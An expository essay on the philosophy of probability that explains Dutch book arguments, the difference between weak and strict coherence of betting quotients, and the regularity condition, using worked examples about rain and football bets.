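# Weak and Strict Coherence of Betting Quotients, and Whether Elicited Probabilities Can Be Exploited

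## Bets, betting quotients and degrees of belief

On the subjective theory of probability, a probability is a particular person's degree of belief in a proposition. Philosophers write it as a number from 0 to 1 and call it a credence. Someone with a credence of 0.4 in rain tomorrow thinks rain somewhat less likely than not. Two people can have different credences on the same evidence without either being mistaken. But each person's credences must be consistent with one another, and the usual way to work out what this requires is to treat them as prices for bets. If an opponent could combine bets at a person's own prices so that the person must lose, then even before the outcome is known, the prices are flawed, and arguably so are the beliefs behind them. The same test applies to any numerical probability, whether it comes from a weather forecaster or a language model.

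Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy developed this approach independently at almost the same time. Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926, but it came out only in 1931, the year after he died at the age of 26. De Finetti had a complete exposition by April 1928 and published first, in 1930. The philosopher Donald Gillies writes in *The subjective theory* that de Finetti seems not to have read Ramsey until after 1937, the year of de Finetti's own paper "Foresight: Its Logical Laws, Its Subjective Sources". That title fairly summarizes the position that logic restricts how a person's credences may combine but leaves many choices open, which the person has to settle from other sources.

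### Why bets

Ramsey needed a way to assign numbers to beliefs. He granted that an instrument, a "psychogalvanometer", might conceivably measure them, but no such device existed. He also considered using the strength of the feeling that accompanies a belief, but rejected this because people's firmest beliefs often come with no feeling at all. Gillies gives the example of a person who cuts a slice of bread to eat and is very sure that it will not poison them, but feels nothing in particular about it.

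Ramsey concluded that how far someone will act on a belief varies with the strength of that belief. A bet is an action with numerical odds, so he endorsed the old method of measuring belief by proposing a bet and seeing what odds a person would take. He also thought this method less artificial than it looks, since anyone who goes to the station is in a sense betting that the train will run.

### The bet itself

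In a bet on a proposition H, the stake, S, is the total amount that goes to the winner. The betting quotient, q, is the price of the bet divided by the stake, so the buyer pays qS. The buyer receives S if H is true and nothing if H is false. Susan Vineberg's *Dutch Book Arguments*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the buyer's net result in a form taken from de Finetti. The seller's net result is the same with the sign reversed.

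| H | Buyer's net result | Seller's net result |
|---|---|---|
| True | S − qS | −(S − qS) |
| False | −qS | qS |

If H is "it will rain tomorrow", the stake is $10 and the betting quotient is 0.4, then the buyer pays $4 for the bet. She receives $10 if it rains, for a net gain of $6, and loses her $4 if it doesn't. The seller loses $6 if it rains and gains $4 if it doesn't. The $10 stake is the total they have at risk, $4 from the buyer and $6 from the seller. A bookmaker would quote this bet at 6 to 4 against rain.

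Selling a bet on H is equivalent to buying one with a negative stake, so the same formula covers buying and selling. For example, putting S = −10 into the buyer's column gives −$6 if it rains and +$4 if it does not, which are the seller's results.

Whether the bet looks attractive depends on the buyer's credence. If her credence in H is p, her expected gain (each possible result multiplied by her probability for it, then added up) is

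p(S − qS) + (1 − p)(−qS) = (p − q)S.

With a credence of 0.55 in rain, she expects to gain $1.50 on average by buying the $10 bet for $4. With a credence of 0.3, she expects to lose $1 by buying and would do better to sell. Her expected gain is zero on both sides only when her credence equals the betting quotient of 0.4, and in that sense the bet is fair by her own estimate. This is why we can infer credences from prices. Alan Hájek's *Dutch Book Arguments* introduces the idea with the simplest case, in which a person whose credence in heads is ½ values a $1 bet on heads at 50 cents and does not mind whether she buys or sells at that price.

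### De Finetti's arrangement

People who are simply asked to name a price may not name an honest one. De Finetti's solution was to split the roles. The agent, whose beliefs are in question, names a quotient for H. The opponent then chooses the stake, which can be positive or negative, so she decides both how large the bet is and whether the agent buys or sells it. He must go through with it either way. Some authors call the opponent the "bookie", which can confuse readers because a racetrack bookmaker posts the odds, as the agent does here. The arrangement is a form of elicitation, which is any procedure that obtains a numerical probability from a person or a language model.

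Gillies explains the point of the split with a share dealer. If a customer says she wants to sell 100 BP shares and asks what they are worth, the dealer has a reason to name a figure below his real estimate, hoping to buy them cheaply. If she says she wants to buy, he has a reason to name a higher one. If she does not say which, an error in either direction could cost him money. The same holds for quotients. Suppose the agent's credence in rain is 0.4 and the stake is $10. If he announces 0.3, the opponent can buy the bet from him, and by his own estimate he will lose $1 on average. If he announces 0.5, she can sell it to him, with the same expected loss. He can be sure of an expected loss of zero only if he announces 0.4.

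This incentive works on a cautious agent, who guards against the worst choice the opponent could make. But an agent with a hunch about her intentions can try to profit from the hunch. If he thinks she will probably buy, he should quote high, like the dealer. If he thinks her equally likely to buy and to sell, whatever he quotes and whatever the weather, his expected gain is zero at every quotient and honesty has no advantage. De Finetti eventually gave up on betting as a measure of belief, arguing that it "does not pertain to probability but to the Theory of Games". By then he preferred scoring rules, which penalise forecasts according to how they turn out.

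The size of the stakes matters too. De Finetti's early papers used money, which only works as a measure over a certain range. A person whose entire savings come to £500 cannot sensibly risk all of it on tomorrow's weather, whatever his credence. Ramsey saw that very small stakes also distort betting, because of a "reluctance to bother about trifles", and took the stakes to be in utility, a scale of how much a person values an outcome. Gillies doubts that anyone can satisfactorily compare the utility of an hour's swimming with that of an hour's reading. He would instead have the opponent pick a sum large enough to make the agent think but too small to harm him. De Finetti showed that people can at least state betting quotients. He had his students and the porter give them for Italian football matches, and the porter, who knew the most about football, nearly always did best.

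Even with sensible stakes, a person's price for a bet can differ from their credence. Hájek observes that someone who needs $1 for the bus home may gamble at otherwise unreasonable odds for a chance of getting it. Sellers collect their money at once while buyers wait for theirs, so the two sides of a bet at a single price may not be equally attractive. Real dealers quote one price for buying and another for selling. Outside de Finetti's arrangement, people can also refuse to bet.

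Vineberg discusses a harder case, in which a person knows that a statement is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood but has no idea which. A credence of 0.5 seems reasonable, yet she knows that 0.5 cannot be the fair price, because the bet is certain to be worth either the whole stake or nothing. This mismatch does not depend on money or timing, and it is a real problem for the claim that credences simply are betting quotients.

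The coherence theorems simplify betting by assuming that an agent values every extra dollar equally, buys and sells bets at the same price, and takes any bet at that price. They also assume that his credences are exact numbers. De Finetti admitted that this was a fiction but defended it as useful because calculation needs exact inputs, even though the answers are no more precise than the original beliefs.

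### The axioms of probability

The restrictions on an agent's quotients turn out to be the ordinary laws of probability, which are short when there are only finitely many cases. List the cases so that exactly one of them must happen. For a football match they might be a home win, a draw and an away win. Every proposition about the result is then true in some of these cases and false in the rest: "the home side avoids defeat" is true if there is a home win or a draw. Write P(A) for the probability of a proposition A, and Ω for a proposition that is true in every case. The axioms are:

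1. No probability is negative: P(A) ≥ 0.
2. A proposition that is true in every case has probability 1: P(Ω) = 1.
3. If A and B cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

In practice this means giving each case a number no lower than 0, making the numbers add up to 1, and finding the probability of any proposition by adding the numbers for the cases in which it is true. If a home win has probability 0.5, a draw 0.3 and an away win 0.2, the home side avoids defeat with probability 0.8. It follows that no probability is higher than 1, and that the probabilities of a proposition and its negation sum to 1.

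Bets can also carry conditions. A conditional bet on A given B goes ahead only if B is true; if B is false, the seller refunds the price. The quotient for such a bet serves as the conditional probability P(A | B), and the law for it is

P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B).

In the football example, the probability of a home win given that the home side avoids defeat is 0.5 divided by 0.8, or 0.625. Andrei Kolmogorov, whose 1933 axioms are standard in mathematics, used this equation to define conditional probability. De Finetti treated it as a claim about the prices of two kinds of bet, so it needed a proof.

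The probability axioms don't mention betting, and a person's betting quotients could violate all of them. A theorem connects the axioms to betting by showing that an agent's quotients satisfy them exactly when no opponent can choose bets at those quotients that lose the agent money in every case.

### Three ways to lose

An agent can lose a bet even when nothing was wrong with their prices. Whether the loss indicates a problem with the prices depends on what else could have happened. The three examples below all concern rain tomorrow, with a $1 stake on each bet, and the later sections discuss the losses in the same order.

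| Kind of loss | What the agent buys | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in every case | A bet on rain for $0.60 and a bet on no rain for $0.60 | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |
| Possible loss, no possible gain | A bet on rain for $1 | $0 | −$1 |
| Ordinary loss | A bet on rain for $0.90 | +$0.10 | −$0.90 |

The agent who pays 60 cents for each side spends $1.20 and gets exactly $1 back. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each acceptable at the agent's quotients but together certain to lose the agent money. The opponent can construct one from the agent's prices without knowing anything about the weather.

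Paying a full dollar for a $1 bet on rain is less obviously foolish, because the agent gets his money back if it rains. But he can lose the dollar and cannot gain anything. A set of bets that gains in no possible case and loses in at least one is a weak Dutch book. The betting quotients here, 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, satisfy every axiom of probability, so ruling out the bet requires a further condition.

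The 90-cent bet could have won. If the day stays dry, the agent may have been unlucky or may have badly misjudged the weather, and his prices alone do not show which. An opponent with a better forecast can win money from him on bets like this, but her advantage comes from what she knows about the world. As Hájek points out, even an opponent who knew every outcome in advance could not use that knowledge to make him lose whatever happens. De Finetti's porter had this sort of advantage over the students, who could not have removed it by checking that their numbers added up. Ordinary losses can also be far larger than sure ones. Hájek notes that a certain loss of a penny is better than a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars.

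### Two senses of "coherence"

The terms for these distinctions are not settled. De Finetti called credences coherent when they are not open to a Dutch book, and most later writers have followed him. Ramsey used "consistency" for much the same thing, but that term fell out of favour because it already had a different meaning in deductive logic. Vineberg calls credences "incoherent" when they violate the axioms, and by the theorem above these are the same credences that are open to a Dutch book.

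More confusingly, Abner Shimony used "coherence" for a stronger condition that also excludes weak Dutch books. John Kemeny called this condition "strict fairness", and by the time Ian Hacking listed the variants in *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (1968), many people were calling it "strict coherence". So the agent who pays $1 for a $1 bet on rain is coherent in de Finetti's sense but incoherent in Shimony's.

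Here, weak coherence means immunity to Dutch books, and strict coherence means immunity to both Dutch books and weak Dutch books. Strict coherence therefore implies weak coherence, but not the reverse.

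## Weak coherence and the Dutch book theorem

Two results link weak coherence to the axioms of probability. The Dutch book theorem is that if an agent's betting quotients violate any axiom, an opponent can make a Dutch book against him with finitely many bets. The converse theorem is that if the quotients satisfy the axioms, no finite set of bets at those quotients is a Dutch book.

Both results assume that the agent has named a quotient for every proposition about the cases. If he has named only a few, he is safe from a Dutch book as long as someone could fill in the missing quotients without breaking an axiom.

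Let Q(A) be his quotient for A, and suppose the opponent sets stakes S₁, …, Sₙ on the propositions A₁, …, Aₙ, with a negative stake wherever she wants him to sell. In any one case he ends up with

S₁(t₁ − Q(A₁)) + … + Sₙ(tₙ − Q(Aₙ)),

where each t is 1 if the proposition is true in that case and 0 if it is false. The opponent has a Dutch book if she can find stakes that make this total negative in every case.

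### A book against each violation

Vineberg's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows, for each probability axiom, how to construct a Dutch book of at most three bets against an agent whose betting quotients violate it. Suppose that an agent's quotient for rain is −0.10, which violates the axiom that probabilities cannot be negative. He is then willing to pay an opponent 10 cents to accept a bet that pays her $1 if it rains. He loses 10 cents if it stays dry and $1.10 if it rains.

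A proposition that is true in every case, such as "it will rain or it won't", must have a quotient of exactly 1. If he prices it at 0.95, the opponent buys the bet for 95 cents and is certain to collect a dollar, so he loses 5 cents. If he prices it at 1.05, she sells it to him, and he loses 5 cents by paying $1.05 for a certain dollar.

The argument for additivity uses three bets. In the football example, the agent's quotient was 0.5 for a home win and 0.3 for a draw, so his quotient for "the home side avoids defeat" should be 0.8. If it is only 0.7, the opponent sells him the bets on a home win and a draw, and buys the bet on avoiding defeat from him.

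| Result | Buys home win at $0.50 | Buys draw at $0.30 | Sells "avoids defeat" at $0.70 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | +$0.50 | −$0.30 | −$0.30 | −$0.10 |
| Draw | −$0.50 | +$0.70 | −$0.30 | −$0.10 |
| Away win | −$0.50 | −$0.30 | +$0.70 | −$0.10 |

He has paid 80 cents and received 70, and the payouts cancel after the match, so he loses 10 cents. If his quotient for avoiding defeat is too high, say 0.9, the opponent reverses every bet. The bettor then receives 80 cents for the two separate bets and pays 90 cents for the combined one. The payouts cancel again, and he loses 10 cents whatever the score.

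The opponent chooses the stakes, so she can turn a loss of 10 cents into a loss of $100 by multiplying them all by a thousand. She can also repeat the bets. In *Coherence* (1987), Brian Skyrms imagines a bookmaker who trades contracts that each pay a pound of gold. He values a contract on the horse Stewball winning at one ounce, a contract on Molly winning at one ounce, and a contract on either horse winning at four ounces. A customer with two ounces can buy the two separate contracts, sell them back as the combined contract for four ounces, and have enough to do it twice more.

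The law for conditional probability has its own book. The agent's quotients for a home win and for avoiding defeat are now 0.5 and 0.8, so his quotient for a home win given that the home side avoids defeat should be 0.625. Suppose it is 0.7. The opponent sells him the conditional bet for 70 cents, with a refund if the home side loses. She then buys two bets from him: a $1 bet on a home win for 50 cents, and a 70-cent bet on an away win, at his quotient of 0.2, for 14 cents. His results are:

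- Home win: 0.30 − 0.50 + 0.14 = −$0.06
- Draw: −0.70 + 0.50 + 0.14 = −$0.06
- Away win: 0 + 0.50 − 0.56 = −$0.06

If his conditional quotient is below 0.625, she takes the other side of all three bets.

### Why coherent quotients are safe

The converse has a short proof by expected value. Suppose the agent's quotients satisfy the axioms, so that they can serve as probabilities for the cases. Each bet at his own quotient then has an expected gain of (p − q)S = 0, because p = q. Expected gains add, so any finite set of these bets also has an expected gain of zero.

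But that expected gain is a weighted average of his results in the different cases, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. If he lost money in every case, the average would be negative, so there is at least one case in which he does not lose.

For example, with quotients of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for a home win, a draw and an away win, he might buy a $10 bet on a home win and sell a $10 bet on an away win. He gains $7 if the home side wins, loses $3 on a draw and loses $13 if the away side wins. His average result, weighted by the quotients, is 0.5 × 7 − 0.3 × 3 − 0.2 × 13, which is zero. The opponent can make some of his results as bad as she likes, but only by making others better.

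The proof does not rule out one kind of weak Dutch book, a set of bets that loses in a case with probability 0 and breaks even in all the others. The average of such a set would still be zero.

John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955. Hájek thinks Ramsey knew of it, although no proof by Ramsey survives. The restriction to finitely many bets matters because infinite sets of bets raise separate problems about additivity.

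### From the theorem to a rule about belief

So far this is mathematics, and nobody disputes it. The Dutch book argument goes further and concludes that a person whose credences violate the axioms is irrational. Hájek sets out what it needs in addition to the theorem:

1. The agent's credences match his betting quotients.
2. If a Dutch book exists at his quotients, an opponent could make him lose whatever happens.
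3. Anyone open to such a loss is irrational.

Hájek adds that the argument also needs the converse theorem as a premise. If coherent agents were equally exposed to sure losses, the exposure would be no reason to be coherent. He compares leaving out the converse to warning that everyone who breaks a certain rule will eventually die, when everyone who keeps it will die too. The standard of rationality is also an ideal one, for an agent who sees every logical consequence of his beliefs.

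The philosopher Brian Hedden has objected to the premise that credences match quotients. Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, illustrates the objection with Cináed, who is 60 percent confident that it will rain and 20 percent confident that it won't. By the usual matching rule, his fair price for a £100 bet on rain is £60, so he should be glad to sell one for £65. But if he weights each result by his actual credence in it, his expected gain from selling is

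0.6 × (−£35) + 0.2 × £65 = −£8,

and he should refuse. The formula (p − q)S hides this possibility because it uses 1 − p as the weight for the case in which the bet loses. That assumes his credences in rain and no rain add up to 1, which is part of what the argument was supposed to prove.

Pettigrew replies that expected value is an unreliable guide for someone whose credences are incoherent. Suppose two people both have credence 0 in no rain, but one has credence 0.01 in rain and the other has 0.99. If they go by expected value, both should pay anything up to £100 for a £100 bet on rain, which is surely wrong for the first. The advice can also depend on how finely the agent divides the cases. Suppose Cináed's credence is 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, but 0.2 in each of "rain with wind" and "rain without wind" and 0.3 in each of the two matching dry cases. He must choose between a £10 bet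 on rain and a £10 bet on no rain, each priced at £4. The bet on rain has the higher expected value if he counts two cases, but the bet on no rain does if he counts four.

Pettigrew suggests that an incoherent agent may price bets by either method, and that his credences are irrational if either one permits a sure loss. This preserves the argument, but the matching rule has odd results of its own. Someone with a credence of 0.99 in both a proposition and its negation would have to pay £98 for a £100 bet on the proposition, and Pettigrew grants that the £50 limit given by expected value is more sensible.

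### Refusing to bet

The agent can also keep his money by declining the bets. Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos (1989), in *Against Conditionalization*, point out that whatever his credences are, he can use deductive logic alone to see that a set of bets loses in every case. They accept that if someone forced him to post quotients and take every bet offered, coherent quotients would protect him from a sure loss. But he may not need that protection, and always assuming a clever and hostile opponent seems to them closer to paranoia than to rationality.

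The quotients he posts also don't have to be his credences. Like the share dealer, he may do better to quote above them when he expects nearly all his customers to buy.

Defenders of the argument can concede all this. Skyrms agrees that an agent might even profit from posting incoherent quotients, and calls the cunning bettor a "dramatic device". On this view, it does not matter whether such a bettor exists. The agent's credences imply that each bet in the book is fair, even if the agent declines them all. These assessments cannot all be right, because fair bets cannot add up to a certain loss.

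This reply gives up the claim that incoherent people are likely to lose money. That seems to me a correct reading of the theorem, which proves only that a losing set of bets exists.

### Taking the bets together

The books against additivity and the conditional law contain several bets, and the agent has agreed to them only one at a time. To conclude that he would accept the whole set, we need the package principle. Under this principle, the value he puts on a collection of bets is the sum of the values he puts on each.

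Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, describes a man who would accept either of two bets but not both. He has $2, the bus home costs $1 and a cab costs $6. He would happily risk $1 to win $6 if a die lands on 6, and he would take the same bet on a 5. But he won't take both, because if he loses both he has to walk. Hájek adds that placing one bet can affect another. A man may be confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood, but if she hates him betting on politics, betting on Labour makes him less likely to win the bet on her mood.

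In the football example, a bet on a home win and a bet on a draw together pay exactly what a single bet on the home team avoiding defeat pays. Logic therefore requires the agent to value the pair and the single bet equally. It does not obviously require the pair's value to equal the sum of the two bets' separate values. The package principle adds that requirement, and an agent who rejects it can violate additivity without contradicting himself.

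Skyrms replies that the man with the bus fare shows only that dollars are a poor measure of value. If the payoffs are in utility, they already include the value of winning or losing, and the payoffs of two bets can be added by definition. He compares the objection to claiming that arithmetic is wrong because a quart of water and a quart of alcohol make less than two quarts of liquid. But the standard definition of utility starts from rules for rational preference, and Ramsey had already derived the laws of probability from such rules. If we rely on them, the Dutch book argument may be redundant. Skyrms accepts the connection and says that serious critics will have to challenge utility theory as well.

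Armendt tries to do without a full theory of utility. If the man dislikes the prospect of losing two bets more than twice as much as losing one, he should feel the same about doubling the stake on a single bet. But then his quotient for that bet depends on the stake, and the betting model already assumes that it does not. So the man's complaint is about measuring belief by quotients at all. Armendt admits that this does not cover the opposite case, in which the package is worth more than its parts. For example, someone might pay more for one broad insurance policy than for two narrow ones combined.

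### Sure gains

Reversing every bet in a Dutch book turns the sure loss into a sure gain. The agent who buys bets on rain and no rain for 60 cents each is certain to lose 20 cents, but if he sells both at the same prices, he is certain to gain 20 cents. Hájek uses this to construct a parallel "Czech Book" argument, in which the prospect of a sure gain is a reason to violate the axioms. If only bets at the agent's exact quotients count, the two arguments are equally good, because incoherent agents are open to both sure losses and sure gains, and coherent agents are open to neither.

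His repair is to consider every bet that the agent finds fair or favourable, at the agent's own quotient or a better price. Incoherent agents remain open to a sure loss, because the original book is still available. Coherent agents remain safe, because each bet has an expected gain of zero or more, and so does any finite set of them. But coherent agents, like incoherent ones, can now make sure gains. For example, if someone with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain can buy one-dollar bets on them for 50 and 30 cents, he pays 80 cents for a certain dollar.

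The repair restores the asymmetry but does not make a loss any more likely in practice. Vineberg notes that an incoherent agent might still meet only people who offer him the profitable side of a bet.

### A loss as a sign of inconsistency

Even if incoherence did cost someone money, that might not make it a fault in their beliefs. Christensen remarked that if the "Bayesian Thought Police" tortured everyone who violated the probability axioms, violating them would be unwise, but the threat of torture wouldn't make the beliefs themselves faulty.

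Ramsey's brief comment on Dutch books suggests an answer. He wrote that the choices of a person with incoherent beliefs would depend on the form in which the options were offered to him, "which would be absurd", and only then mentioned that a cunning bettor could exploit him. Skyrms and Armendt take this to mean that the loss is a symptom of an underlying inconsistency. In the football example, the agent values the same set of payoffs at 80 cents when he sees it as two bets and at 70 cents when he sees it as one. The opponent profits by buying at the lower price and selling at the higher.

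Armendt calls this "divided-mind inconsistency," which means giving the same thing two different evaluations at the same time. He considers it a flaw even when it is harmless or when a large enough reward makes it worth having.

This reading fits additivity best, provided the package principle holds. It is less natural for an agent who has a credence of 0.9 in a single logical truth and no other opinions. Armendt would say that the agent values a bet that is certain to pay $1 differently from a gift of $1. But the agent may not have noticed that the two are equivalent. Vineberg gives the example of someone who is unsure of Fermat's Last Theorem because she hasn't heard that it has been proved, and Hájek asks whether such a person is inconsistent or just not logically omniscient.

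A different objection, in Christensen's *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized* (1996), is that it seems strange to locate an intellectual mistake in someone's preferences among bets. Someone who is more confident that P is true than that "P or Q" is true has made an intellectual mistake, and an agent with beliefs but no preferences could make the same one. Christensen proposes instead that credences "sanction" certain bets as fair. A credence of ⅔ sanctions odds of 2 to 1, other things being equal, even if the agent has good reasons not to bet. If an agent's credences sanction odds that anyone could exploit by reasoning alone, the credences are defective. Christensen presents this as intuitive support for the axioms rather than a knock-down proof.

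In a later version, he limited the claim about bets to "simple agents", who care only about money and value every dollar equally, and then extended the conclusion to everyone else. Vineberg objects that even for simple agents, the sure loss results from their credences and preferences together, so it cannot show that the credences alone are at fault. She concludes that the argument establishes a defect in how incoherent agents evaluate their options, if their credences guide those evaluations in the usual way. She sees little reason to think that rationality requires credences to guide evaluations in this way.

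### Which losses count as certain

Everyone agrees on the list of possible cases in the football examples, but it is harder to say what counts as a loss "in every case" when the argument is supposed to cover all of a person's beliefs. For example, water could not have been anything but H₂O, so a bet against "water is H₂O" is bound to lose. Yet Hájek points out that a person who knows no chemistry can reasonably be unsure whether water is H₂O.

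Beliefs about one's own beliefs cause a related problem. Anna Mahtani, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (2015), describes Charlotte, whose credence that London is a capital city is 0.75. Charlotte is unsure what that credence is, and has a credence of 0.8 that it is 0.75. An opponent who knows her credences can buy from her, for 80 pence, a £1 bet that her credence about London is 0.75. Charlotte is certain to lose 20 pence, because her credences both lead her to accept the bet and determine its outcome. On the usual account she is therefore incoherent, but Mahtani thinks that a coherent person can be unsure of her own credences, just as she can be unsure of her blood group.

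Mahtani's solution borrows from logic, where a set of sentences is inconsistent if no interpretation of its non-logical words makes all of them true. She proposes that a set of bets shows incoherence only if it loses under every interpretation of the claims. We can picture an opponent who sees the agent's credences and the logical structure of each claim, but doesn't know what words like "whale" mean.

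She can still exploit Alan, who has a credence of 0.6 that all whales are mammals and 0.5 that not all are. He pays £1.10 for the two bets and gets £1 back, whatever "whale" means. Charlotte can't be exploited this way, because if "credence" meant half of a person's credence, the figure for London would be 0.375, the claim that it is 0.75 would be false, and she would keep the 80 pence.

On this account, the Dutch book arguments for the probability axioms still work, but a person no longer has to be certain of her own credences. The argument for the Reflection principle, which requires her to defer to her future credences, also fails. In Mahtani's counterexample, Delia suspects that by 10 p.m. she will be drunk and far too confident that kebabs are healthy. She sensibly doesn't defer to that future opinion, although on the usual account three bets would guarantee her a loss of 4 pence.

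Mahtani acknowledges that the claim "there are at least two things" is an awkward case. It contains only logical words, so reinterpretation cannot make it false, and an opponent who knows it is true could exploit anyone who doubts it. Mahtani suggests barring the opponent from using any such knowledge of the world.

Joel Pust, in *Dutch Books and Logical Form*, argues that her test is also too lenient. A person can pass it while doubting that if one thing is taller than a second, and the second is taller than a third, then the first is taller than the third. "Taller" is not a logical word, so some interpretation makes the claim false, but Pust thinks that a rational person must be certain of it. He also doubts that Charlotte passes the test. Logicians have developed formal logics for credence and for words like "my" and "now". If these count as logical vocabulary, the opponent can recognise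 a claim about Charlotte's current credence from its form alone, and can again offer the bet that costs her 20 pence.

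## Strict coherence and bets that can lose but cannot win

The proof that coherent quotients are safe from Dutch books left one gap, for cases to which the agent gives a probability of 0. Suppose his quotients are 0.6 for a home win, 0.4 for an away win and 0 for a draw. His price for a $100 bet on a draw is then $0, so an opponent can take the bet from him for free.

| Result | Agent sells a $100 bet on a draw for $0 |
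|---|---|
| Home win | $0 |
| Draw | −$100 |
| Away win | $0 |

His quotients satisfy every axiom of probability, so he is weakly coherent but not strictly coherent.

### The results of 1955

Ian Hacking quotes Abner Shimony's definition of strict coherence in *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence*. A set of betting rates is not strictly coherent if someone can choose stakes at which the bettor "can at best lose nothing" and will lose money in at least one possible outcome. Flaminio, Hosni and Montagna (2018), in *Strict Coherence on Many-Valued Events*, state the same condition as a requirement that, whatever the stakes, an agent who loses in some case must gain in another.

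Shimony was writing about confirmation, the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis. Rudolf Carnap had proposed axioms for confirmation in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), and he was especially interested in "regular" probability functions, which give 0 only to contradictions and 1 only to logical truths. Critics complained that he had not justified his axioms, and betting offered a way to justify them. Shimony proved that when there are finitely many cases, strictly coherent quotients must be regular probabilities.

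John Kemeny proved the converse later the same year. He called regularity a highly controversial axiom and showed that it is exactly what an agent must add to the other axioms to meet Shimony's standard as well as de Finetti's. Lehman (1955) reached the same result independently in *On confirmation and rational betting*. He too wanted to connect de Finetti's work with Carnap's, and he interpreted a degree of confirmation as the rate at which someone who knew the evidence would bet on a hypothesis. He took the term "dutch book" from professional bookmakers, who have to avoid such books in practice.

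### Proof for finitely many cases

Suppose the agent has named a quotient for every proposition about a finite list of cases. His quotients are strictly coherent exactly when they satisfy the probability axioms and are regular, meaning that every proposition true in at least one case has a quotient above 0.

Strict coherence requires both. It includes weak coherence, so by the Dutch book theorem the quotients must satisfy the axioms. And if some possible proposition had a quotient of 0, the opponent could take a bet on it for nothing, as she did with the draw.

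For the other direction, let the cases have probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, all above 0, and let g₁, …, gₙ be the agent's results from some set of bets. Each bet has an expected gain of zero at his own quotients, so

p₁g₁ + … + pₙgₙ = 0.

If he loses money in case i, then gᵢ is negative. Because pᵢ is above 0, pᵢgᵢ is also negative, so the other terms must have a positive sum to bring the total to zero. At least one of them must therefore be positive, which means he gains money in the corresponding case. If pᵢ were 0, pᵢgᵢ would be 0 however large the loss, and no gain would be needed to balance it.

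The same equation gives the minimum size of the gain. If he loses an amount L in a case with probability p, his results in the other cases must average pL/(1 − p), so he gains at least that much in one of them. For a loss of $999 in a case with probability 0.001, that minimum is $1. Strict coherence therefore guarantees a possible gain whenever a loss is possible, but the gain may be tiny compared with the loss.

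Corsato, Pelessoni and Vicig list two equivalent forms of regularity in *Weak Dutch Books versus Strict Consistency*. The first is that no proposition that could be false has a probability of 1. This follows from considering negations, since certainty that there will be no draw is the same as a credence of 0 in a draw. The second is that if one proposition implies another but not the reverse, the other must be strictly more probable. For example, the home side avoids defeat if it wins or draws, so the probability that it avoids defeat is the probability that it wins plus the probability of a draw, and the first two are equal only if the probability of a draw is 0.

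### When the agent has priced only some propositions

An agent can be open to a weak Dutch book without quoting 0 or 1 for anything. Suppose that he quotes 0.6 for a home win and 0.4 for an away win, and has never thought about draws. The opponent sells him a bet on each, which pays $1 if that side wins. He pays a dollar in total and gets it back if either side wins, but loses it if they draw.

*Weak Dutch Books with Imprecise Previsions* (Corsato, Pelessoni and Vicig, 2017) works through several examples of this kind. In another, the agent has the same quotient, say 0.5, for a home win and for the home side avoiding defeat. The opponent sells him a $1 bet on the first and buys a $1 bet on the second. The prices cancel, so he breaks even if either side wins and loses the full dollar on a draw. In both examples, the agent has implicitly committed himself to a price of 0 for a draw, the only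 price that would satisfy the axioms.

Flaminio, Hosni and Montagna show that, in general, quotients on a finite set of propositions are strictly coherent exactly when they can be extended to a regular probability on everything that can be built from those propositions with "and", "or" and "not". One regular extension is enough, even if other extensions aren't regular. Suppose the agent quotes only 0.5 for a home win and 0.3 for rain. His quotients are strictly coherent because we can give 0.15 to each of the two rainy combinations and 0.35 to each of the two dry ones, so that every combination has a positive probability. They remain strictly coherent even though another extension gives "rain without a home win" a probability of 0.

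Before this result, strict coherence seemed to require giving up generality. De Finetti's theorem applied to any set of propositions for which the agent chose quotients, whereas Shimony and Kemeny's theorem needed a finite list of cases and a quotient for every proposition about them. Flaminio and colleagues removed both restrictions, although for some infinite collections of propositions no regular probability exists. They also point out that deciding whether a set of quotients is strictly coherent is at least as hard as any problem in NP, a class that includes many problems with no known fast general method. An agent with many interlocking quotients may not easily discover that they imply a probability of 0 for something possible.

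The result can also be shown on a graph, with the quotient for a home win on one axis and the quotient for an away win on the other. The weakly coherent pairs fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Pairs outside it, such as 0.6 and 0.5, are open to a Dutch book. The strictly coherent pairs are those inside the triangle, and pairs on its edges are open only to a weak Dutch book. The pair 0.6 and 0.4 lies on the sloping edge, where a draw has probability 0, while 0.6 and 0.3 lies inside. Flaminio proves in *Three characterizations of strict coherence on infinite-valued events* that this geometrical description also holds for propositions that can be partly true.

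So weak and strict coherence differ only in whether they allow a credence of exactly 0 in something possible, or exactly 1 in something that could be false. Any disagreement about strict coherence is therefore about whether a rational person may have such credences.

### Weakly dominated choices

The most direct argument for strict coherence compares accepting the bets with refusing them. One option strictly dominates another if it is better in every case, and weakly dominates it if it is never worse and is better in at least one case. Refusing a Dutch book strictly dominates accepting it, and refusing a weak Dutch book weakly dominates accepting it. If choosing a weakly dominated option is irrational, it seems that quotients that lead someone to choose one must be defective.

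Some theories of rational betting adopt this principle as an axiom, called "avoiding partial loss". They begin with the set of gambles that an agent finds desirable, and the axiom excludes from this set any gamble that can lose but cannot win. Corsato and colleagues observe that a weaker version of the theory relaxes this axiom and lets an agent treat such gambles as at least marginally desirable.

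A strictly dominated option has a lower expected value than the option that dominates it whatever probabilities the agent assigns, but a weakly dominated option does only if he gives positive probability to a case in which it does worse. The agent who sells the bet on a draw for nothing gives a draw probability zero, so we cannot use expected value to criticize that credence without first assuming it is wrong.

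A defender can reply that avoiding weakly dominated options is a principle in its own right, which settles the choice when expected values are tied. This seems reasonable, but an agent could follow that principle and keep his credence of 0. He would decline to give the bet away, since he loses nothing by refusing.

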